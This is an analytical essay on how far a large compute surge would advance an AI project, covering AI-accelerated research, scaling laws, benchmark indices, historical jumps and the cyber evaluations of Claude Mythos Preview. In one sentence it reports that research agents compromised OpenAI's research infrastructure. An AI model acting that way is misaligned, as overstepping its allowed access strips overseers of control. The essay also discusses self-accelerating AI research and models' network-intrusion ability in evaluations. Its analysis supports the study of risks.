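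The same relation can be applied in reverse to a surge. A seven-month doubling time is about 3.3-fold growth a year, and compute grew at nearly that rate, so a permanent hundredfold rise in all R&D compute would eventually make task lengths about a hundred times longer, equal to 3.9 years of progress at the trend rate. If the project enlarges only its training run, the gain depends on γ, which the researchers estimate at 0.454. Task lengths would then grow about eightfold, worth 1.8 years, and the remaining two years or so would have to come from better algorithms.

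This goes well beyond what Whitfill and colleagues tested. Their historical data contain no sudden jumps, and two quantities that grow steadily for seven years will look proportional whatever the relationship between them. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn compute into results. With r and λ both at 1 and fivefold growth, it implies that a permanent hundredfold rise in research compute would bring more than half of its software gain, counted in OOMs, within a month, even though a single large training run takes three months.

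The researchers did check one link directly, the one between compute and task length. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms barely change, and found that task length rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. The fit covered about four orders of magnitude but flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, a surge would gain less than the straight line implies, and a slowdown would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

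### Research with AI agents

A shortage of researchers limits a spending surge less if AI running on the extra chips can do some of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June they had worked less than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

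But agent hours are a poor substitute for human hours on some tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It also expects that compute may matter more as other limits ease. If agents do 80% of a research job instantly, the job finishes five times sooner, but using a hundred times as many agents won't speed it up further until they can do some of the other 20%.

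OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference. A surge that bought more agents would speed up checks on training runs much more than complex coding for inference.

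Agents can also cause delays. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Such a pause would delay a project more if it depended on agents for most of its research.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

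The figure is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale built from many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

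A doubling of overall progress implies a larger speedup in research itself. Suppose training compute grows fivefold and software efficiency tenfold in an ordinary year, for a total of 1.7 OOMs. If training compute still grows fivefold, doubling the total to 3.4 OOMs requires 2.7 OOMs from software instead of one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) similarly estimates that software progress must have sped up two- to threefold. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, achieving this through labour alone would require the square of that increase, or four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelvefold.

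Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate with one another. A spending surge that buys faster agents could therefore avoid part of the loss from parallel work that λ represents.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than twice the output per researcher, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Coding is only part of research, so the eightfold increase doesn't measure the gain in research overall.

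Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. A company whose researchers suddenly got more done would want more chips to test their ideas, so R&D compute would probably have risen along with AI labour. If the two rose in proportion, AI labour accounts for only 55% of the effect METR credited to AI, which lowers METR's figure from 80% to 44%. This explanation would also make METR's finding easier to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues, whose proposition concerns all R&D compute and not just training. But it depends on Anthropic having scaled up its research compute that much, which the incentive alone doesn't prove.

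Reasoning models may also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, and that a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the old one, fit the data best. But METR's baseline period already includes the first year or so of reasoning models, so these models can't easily account for all of the later change.

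Benchmark gains also may not carry over to research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than tests with a clear right answer, and METR itself limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

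If Anthropic's doubled pace became normal everywhere, a hundredfold surge in training compute alone would equal 0.6 years of progress instead of 1.2. If only one project had the better agents, it would pull further ahead each month without buying a larger training run.

### What happens if r is above 1

When AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips supply more research labour, which improves the software again. This feedback is missing when people do the research, because better software doesn't create more researchers. If AI does all the research, labour is the only input, and doubling software efficiency doubles the labour, then each doubling of cumulative research yields r doublings of software efficiency. Even with a fixed stock of chips, successive doublings of efficiency then come faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

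Small differences in r compound quickly. If λ = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, ten doublings take 30 months at r = 1, about 17 months at r = 1.25, and about 74 months at r = 0.8.

If experiments also need compute, r must be higher for progress to accelerate by itself. With chips fixed, the threshold is about 1.5 for an exponent of 0.67 on labour and 1.8 for Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. The 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI is below both thresholds. Their main model cannot produce this kind of acceleration because it treats compute as the only input to research.

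The bar would be lower if doubling software efficiency more than doubled useful labour, as it might when a model becomes able to do new jobs. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he once did. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that a moderate rise in ECI brought a large rise in research labour. He also thinks that a twofold speed-up without a severe shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, though compute could still become a constraint later. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

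The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle whether r is high enough. At any value of r, progress can speed up for a while as agents take over more of the work, then slow down once they do most of it. Cotra points out that labour has to keep growing faster than before just to hold the new pace, since ideas get harder to find. She also notes that extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That extrapolation assumes the feedback that the data can't yet confirm.

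A high enough r would make the conversion from jumps to years unreliable, because the formula divides by a growth rate that no longer holds. In the earlier example with r = 1.25, if one developer has a six-month head start over a rival on the same path, its software is about 4.5 times as efficient when the rival starts. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, the gap is about 35-fold. At the original rate of one doubling every three months, a 35-fold gap would equal 15 months of progress, yet the rival will reach the leader's current level in six months, by which time the gap will be much larger than 35-fold.

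## Checking the result against measured capability

Converting compute to years assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount of capability. Researchers have tested this assumption using prediction errors and test scores, and a few past jumps in spending provide a rougher check.

### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that was always certain of the right word would have a loss of zero.

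In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of compute, a pattern known as a scaling law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A hundredfold surge in compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or 0.79, reducing it by about a fifth. An ordinary year of fivefold growth reduces the loss by 8%, so it takes 2.9 such years to match the surge. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

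This version of the law lets the loss fall to zero, although no model could predict every word of a real text. Later versions apply the power law only to the avoidable error, which is the part above a fixed minimum. The Transformer experiments described earlier gave an exponent of 0.093 for this part, so a hundredfold surge would remove about 35% of it. In both versions, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same percentage reduction, which the argument about surges depends on.

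Lower error doesn't necessarily mean greater capability, however. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the typical probability the model gives the right word rises from 14% to 20%, but we can't tell from that whether it can now repair a program. The loss is an average over every word in the text, so the few words that decide whether a calculation is right hardly affect it. Post-training can also make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

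Test scores are closer to what people care about, but they can't rise above 100%. Mertens and colleagues therefore worked with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the share of questions a model gets right. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. A hundredfold increase adds 1.58, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.9. A model that scored 20% would score 55%, and one that scored 90% would score 98%. The same surge can therefore raise scores much more on a hard test than on an easy one.

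*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports the same S-shaped pattern in the scores a model can reach with good post-training at a given pretraining budget. Scores rise with the logarithm of compute and then level off. Tracking progress for more than a year or two therefore requires a scale on which scores don't level off.

### Many tests on one scale

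For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken the same tests, so the researchers estimated a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, from one equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

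The calculation used no release dates or compute figures. Even so, capability turned out to rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which is much better evidence for the premise than a scale with that relationship built in. The researchers then described the line as:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from compute, and b rises as software improves. Across the three suitable model families, all of them Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. The value of a hundredfold surge follows in three steps:

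1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61.
2. Multiplying by 0.168 gives a gain of 0.77 units, about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.
3. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the gain equals 1.4 years of progress.

The estimate of k is the weakest part of this calculation. The next table shows how much the result depends on k, with progress held at 0.55 units a year.

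| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain from a hundredfold surge | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.55 units | 1.0 |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.77 units | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.92 units | 1.7 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 1.01 units | 1.8 |

The last row is probably too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting one line through all of them counts some of the software gains as gains from compute. The researchers also distrust the low figure for Llama 3.1, though they found no good reason to leave it out.

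The middle estimate of 1.4 years matches the earlier result for sixfold software progress, but the match is hardly separate confirmation, because that software estimate came from the same data and the same k. A wide range of plausible slopes gives between one and two years, which is more useful than the match. All of these estimates rely on extrapolation, since the national project's run would use about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest Llama model in the comparison, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

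### The pace of progress more than doubled

Epoch AI uses the same method for its published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but with different units. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since added models and benchmarks.

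Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. A given gain in points therefore now equals only 43% as many years of progress as before.

The Llama families show how much ECI scores rise with training compute. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter one. It scores 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, a fifty-fold increase in compute added 14 points, or about 8 for each tenfold increase.

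| Slope used | Gain from a hundredfold surge | Value at 6 points a year | Value at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 points per tenfold | 16 points | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Llama 2, 15 points per tenfold | 30 points | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

Compute may add less near the top of the range. Llama 3.1 gained 10 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters but only 3.5 between 70 and 405 billion. At the latter rate, a hundredfold surge would add 9 points, or about eight months of progress at the current pace. With only three models and a margin of error of several points on each score, the smaller gain could easily be noise.

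Estimates of when the pace changed, and by how much, differ somewhat. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15, starting in April 2024, before reasoning models existed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports that the pace rose in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Its method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so its result would be weak evidence alone. About another year of data has since made the evidence for a faster pace much stronger.

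The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. The three measures on which Epoch AI found it lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. A fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If progress on less checkable work has continued at the old pace, a spending surge would amount to more years of progress on that work than the ECI suggests.

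The pace may also be rising again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The 14-point trend would have put the best model at about 168 that week, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months early. Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single score, close to the edge of the range Epoch AI would have expected from the old trend.

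### Faster progress with little extra training compute

Training compute for the best models grew slowly even as capability growth sped up, which suggests that compute was not the main cause of progress. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The conversion formula's fivefold yearly growth describes the models with the most compute, which were often not the most capable.

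OpenAI's o3, one of the models below the threefold limit, scores 21 points higher than GPT-4. If scores rise with compute as they do within the Llama families, tripling compute accounts for only 4 to 7 of those points. The rest must have come from better software, including reasoning, and from more computation per answer.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That is at most five times GPT-4's compute, whereas the compute trend alone would have brought more than a hundredfold increase over the three years between them.

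These figures are evidence against using training compute to measure AI progress in general. Threefold growth over two and a half years is only about 1.55-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold surge would equal more than ten years of growth. The surge would exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but its gain in capability would be worth only one to two years. When the two measures disagree this much, capability is the better guide to how far ahead a project would be.

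But compute still mattered while final training runs grew slowly, because some of the software progress of those years came from experiments that needed many chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. Research spending then rose to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

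Reasoning also gave developers a cheap way to improve their models. Before September 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If pretraining cost $200 million and post-training $2 million, a tenfold increase in post-training would raise the total cost by only 9%. Developers could keep scaling up post-training until it became a large part of the total cost, and Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that they could not keep up the pace for much more than a year. After that, further gains of this kind would need much larger training budgets.

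If progress slows back to 6 points a year, the same surge will again be worth more than twice as many years, but the November score shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### What happened after earlier jumps in spending

The clearest historical case is GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, fifteen months after GPT-2. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows roughly a hundredfold between GPT generations, but Transformer's figures imply an increase closer to three hundredfold in this case. OpenAI kept almost the same design, so most of the difference was scale, and the loss stayed close to the scaling law. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could rarely do.

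GPT-3's hundredfold jump in size over GPT-2 in fifteen months put it about 1.6 years ahead of a trend of fivefold growth a year. AI21 Labs released a slightly larger model in August 2021, fifteen months after GPT-3, so the actual lead in size was a little shorter than the formula gives. Epoch AI's current ECI series starts in 2023, so it can't be used to measure how far ahead GPT-3 was in capability.

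Meta's Llama models offer a test that the index does cover. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, a year after Llama 2 70B, and took about 45 times the training compute. Llama 2 was 11.6 points below the trend for the best models at the time, while Llama 3.1 was only 2.7 below. Meta therefore gained almost 9 points on the trend, or about a year and a half of progress at the pace of that time. The compute formula gives a similar answer. A 45-fold increase is worth 2.4 years of trend growth, and Meta made it in one year, for a gain of about 1.4 years. But Meta started well behind and could learn from what other developers had already done, whereas a project that started in the lead would have had less to copy.

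The table compares several large investments with the ECI trend on the date Epoch AI lists for each model. It gives compute, where known, relative to GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4 | ECI | Trend at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2-fold | 129.0 | 131.7, non-reasoning | 5 months behind |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 10-fold | 137.6 | 135.6, non-reasoning | 4 months ahead |
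| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 10-fold | 137.6 | 143.8, reasoning | 5 months behind |
| Grok 3, April 2025 | 20-fold | 139.1 | 145.4, reasoning | 5 months behind |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 25-fold | 146.9 | 149.0, reasoning | 2 months behind |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Not published | 152.6 | 159.6, reasoning | 6 months behind |

GPT-4.5 appears twice because it was not a reasoning model but came out after reasoning models had changed the trend. Its launch disappointed many people. OpenAI's presentation showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and the much cheaper o3-mini beat it on some tests. Within two months, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model.

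GPT-4.5 nevertheless performed about as well as scaling would predict. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a line through eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and extends it to GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 lands on the line or slightly above it, but other developers had found cheaper ways to get the same gains. A secret project that put all its money into a larger version of last year's model could likewise get the predicted gains while other developers got them for less money.

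GPT-4.5 was also a smaller surge than it seemed. It was a big step for OpenAI, whose models had been getting smaller, but it used only ten times GPT-4's compute after almost two years. On the trend of fivefold growth per year, compute would have grown more than twentyfold in that time.

xAI is a better example of what money can do quickly. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, and by February 2025 it had released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came within one point of the best score five months later. The company had caught up with older rivals in two years, but its spending did not carry it past them. By August 2026 its newest listed model, Grok 4.6, scored 156.2, about seven months behind the trend, although the company had the largest known data centre. How much of that capacity it used to train the model is not public.

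Meta had less success with its next models. It trained Llama 4 Behemoth with more than three times GPT-4's compute, but the model did not clearly beat its rivals. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta did release, was ten months behind the trend in April 2025. Over the following year Meta spent heavily on chips and on hiring researchers from its competitors, and Muse Spark reduced the gap to six months. The money seems to have bought about four months on the trend, although nobody outside Meta can tell how much came from the new staff and how much from the extra compute.

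Anthropic's models may offer a more recent comparison within one company. A commenter on backslashN's post infers that Claude Opus 4.8 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP and that the larger Claude Fable models may have taken more. Fable 5 is in the same class as Claude Mythos, which an outside estimate puts at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If both guesses are right, Fable 5 used at least thirteen times as much compute as Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days earlier, but scored only 5 points higher, a gain worth about four months of progress. Anthropic could have used a larger model to help train Opus, in which case the gap understates the value of the extra compute.

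None of these companies changed only its budget. Their researchers, data and methods also differed, and each timed its model releases partly based on what its rivals were doing. Most of the scores are uncertain by at least two points in either direction, and two points is about two months of progress at the current pace. The cases fit the prediction that a large jump in spending moves a developer forward by months or a couple of years. They can't show what a hundredfold jump would do today for a developer that already has the best methods, because nobody has tried one.

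### Paying for more computation per answer

A project can also spend more on each answer. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and they tend to do better when they can write for longer. This needs no new training run, so the gain arrives as soon as the chips are available.

OpenAI published charts of this effect when it announced o1, its first major reasoning model. On AIME, a math competition for American high-school students, a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning during training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase.

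Other estimates suggest that a thousandfold increase in computation per answer helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. If this relationship holds for increases of other sizes, a hundredfold increase per answer is like training with 21 times the compute. That equals 1.9 years of compute growth at the trend rate, or 0.8 years if software also improves tenfold a year.

Developers pay for training once, however many people use the model, but longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. In an early comparison, a reasoning model wrote about thirty times as much as an ordinary one to get its best results, while the extra training had added only about 1% to the cost of making it.

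A simple example shows when each is cheaper. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and each task costs $1 to run:

1. A training run a hundred times larger costs an extra $49.5 billion.
2. To get the same improvement from longer reasoning, each task needs a thousand times the computation, which adds $999.
3. Dividing $49.5 billion by $999 gives about 50 million tasks.

A government with a few thousand important problems in weapons design or code-breaking would do far better to pay for longer answers. A company with a billion users would quickly pass 50 million tasks, so it would do better to train the larger model. With a fixed number of chips, using a hundred times as much computing power per answer also means answering a hundredth as many questions.

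Developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, either. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that this stage had used about as much compute as pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten. In late 2025 this looked like a reason to expect slower progress, but the best ECI score rose by 24 points over the next thirteen months, so developers either found more efficient methods or had other ways to improve their models.

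Published scores already include some of the benefit of longer reasoning. Any customer can buy "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computation per answer. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score 2 to 3 points higher than the standard ones, which is about two months of progress.

A surge in this kind of spending gives a project little lasting protection, because a rival with enough chips can copy it the same day. The spending also helps more on some problems than others. On some tests, scores level off well below 80% however long the model reasons, and only a better model can raise them further.

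## Whether steep capability thresholds defeat the argument

On a general scale of capability, a hundredfold surge in training compute is worth roughly one to two years of ordinary progress. The surge could matter more than that figure suggests if it carried one developer across a threshold where a small gain in capability has a much larger effect. For example, the developer's model might become able to break into well-defended networks or run a research project without help, and even a lead of a few months could then matter a great deal.

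### How nuclear weapons, aircraft and missiles jumped ahead

Chemical explosives improved very slowly for about a thousand years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* rates each explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same job. On that measure explosives went from about 0.5 to 2, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. The usual formula turns the jump into years:

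1. From 0.5 to 2 is a factor of four, or 0.60 OOM, in a thousand years.
2. From 2 to 4,500 is a factor of 2,250, or 3.35 OOMs.
3. Dividing 3.35 by 0.60 gives 5.6, so the jump equals about 5,600 years at the earlier pace.

The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But no amount of money would have brought a chemical explosive anywhere near 4,500. Physics determined the size of the jump, and the money affected when it happened.

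Nuclear chain reactions have a sharp threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, though in a small lump most of them escape. Suppose each split causes k more on average. If k is below 1, one split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, but once k passes 1, the reaction goes from producing a little heat to growing until the material blows itself apart. AI research would have a similar threshold if r became high enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

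The jump in transatlantic speed came instead from an increase in aeroplanes' range. Ships were the fastest way across until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop, so their speed didn't count towards the record. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the record liner, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record at once. AI Impacts calculates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, at about 30 mph, would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed in 1903.

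Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to produce a jump in crossing speed, because it is unpowered for most of its flight and needs to reach about 7,000 knots to get across. Even that minimum was hundreds of years ahead of the trend. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, cut the travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts points out that someone who watched rocket speeds climb could have predicted the jump.

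Gains in AI could accumulate in the same way. Models might learn more about biology or network security every year while remaining too unreliable to finish a long job alone. Once they became reliable enough, all that knowledge would become useful at once.

Jumps like these are rare, however, and AI lacks one of their usual causes. The Wright brothers got ahead quickly partly because few people were working on powered flight. Many companies are competing to build AI, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any important system first. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest.

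AI Impacts finds the arguments for a jump at AGI uncompelling, though not decisively so. Some people expect a jump because fairly small changes in our ancestors' brains seem to have greatly increased what they could do. But evolution favoured intelligence only indirectly, when it helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas AI developers aim at it all the time.

### How small gains in reliability affect long tasks

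Suppose a task has n steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p:

chance of finishing = p^n

On a task with 100 steps, a model that is 95% reliable at each step finishes 0.6% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. To a user, the system would go from useless to dependable, although its reliability at each step rose by only about five percentage points.

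The effect of a surge on such a task depends heavily on how capable the model already is. On MMLU-Pro, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.9. The table applies that ratio to each step of a 100-step task. Nobody has shown that a ratio measured on exam questions holds for the steps of a long task, so the figures are only an illustration.

| Reliability per step before the surge | After the surge | Chance of finishing before | Chance of finishing after |
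|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.1% | practically zero | 0.7% |
| 95% | 98.9% | 0.6% | 34% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 37% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 90% | 98% |

The surge advances AI progress by the same number of years in every row, but it would look like a waste of money in the first row and a breakthrough in the second.

But the curve is less steep than people often assume. At the MMLU-Pro rate, raising the score on a single question from 10% to 90% takes 5.6 OOMs of compute. The same rise on a long task takes 3.9 OOMs, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand, because the error per step must fall about 22-fold either way. Extra steps mostly delay the rise, and progress on long tasks looks sudden largely because the score stays near zero for so long beforehand. If compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, the rise on a long task takes about 2.3 years, and a hundredfold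 surge covers half of it.

Real tasks also break the formula's assumptions. A model that corrects its own mistakes can do much better than p^n, and one that builds on an early mistake can do worse. If nearly all the difficulty lies in one step, the task behaves like a single question.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models of increasing size scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The paper collected dozens of such cases.

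A year later, Stanford researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the way researchers scored the tests had created the jumps. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right usually receives no credit, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they used a much larger set of questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

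This explains many of the jumps, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about surges. Partial-credit scoring lets researchers see that an ability is developing, but it doesn't change what the ability can be used for. A program that is 95% correct may still crash. All-or-nothing scoring is more realistic for many of the tasks that governments worry about.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case either. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their error in predicting text instead of by size. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a model either learned the skill or failed to in each run, and larger models learned it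 in a greater share of runs. If a project can afford only one enormous final run, whether the model learns a given skill might therefore depend partly on luck.

Researchers have predicted average performance further ahead than they have predicted single abilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a successful forecast of the model's average results on a set of programming problems, based on models with no more than a thousandth of its compute, or three OOMs less. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict when single abilities would appear by giving small models extra training on each task. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much compute, which is 0.6 OOM. A hundredfold surge is two OOMs, more than three times that distance, so it could take a developer well past the point where anyone had a tested method of predicting particular abilities.

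### Hacking ability in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from computer security, where testers measure both partial progress and complete success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A 38% increase in the average number of steps therefore came with a rise in the rate of complete success from zero to 30%.

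Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Anthropic considered that reason enough to withhold the model from the public. It gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws then rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

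But Epoch AI doubts that the new model explains the whole rise, because the credits were a surge in spending and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools. Spending on running models can therefore have a sudden real-world effect even if the models have improved only a little.

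Commentators disagreed more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model was on trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but had crossed a threshold where its hacking ability became frightening. *5 Takes on Mythos* also describes a "dangerous threshold effect". Both descriptions are consistent with a seven-month jump, in which the index rose somewhat early and Anthropic changed how it released its models.

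There were signs before the threshold was crossed. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump in February 2026. Anyone who followed the field therefore had a clear warning about two months before Mythos Preview.

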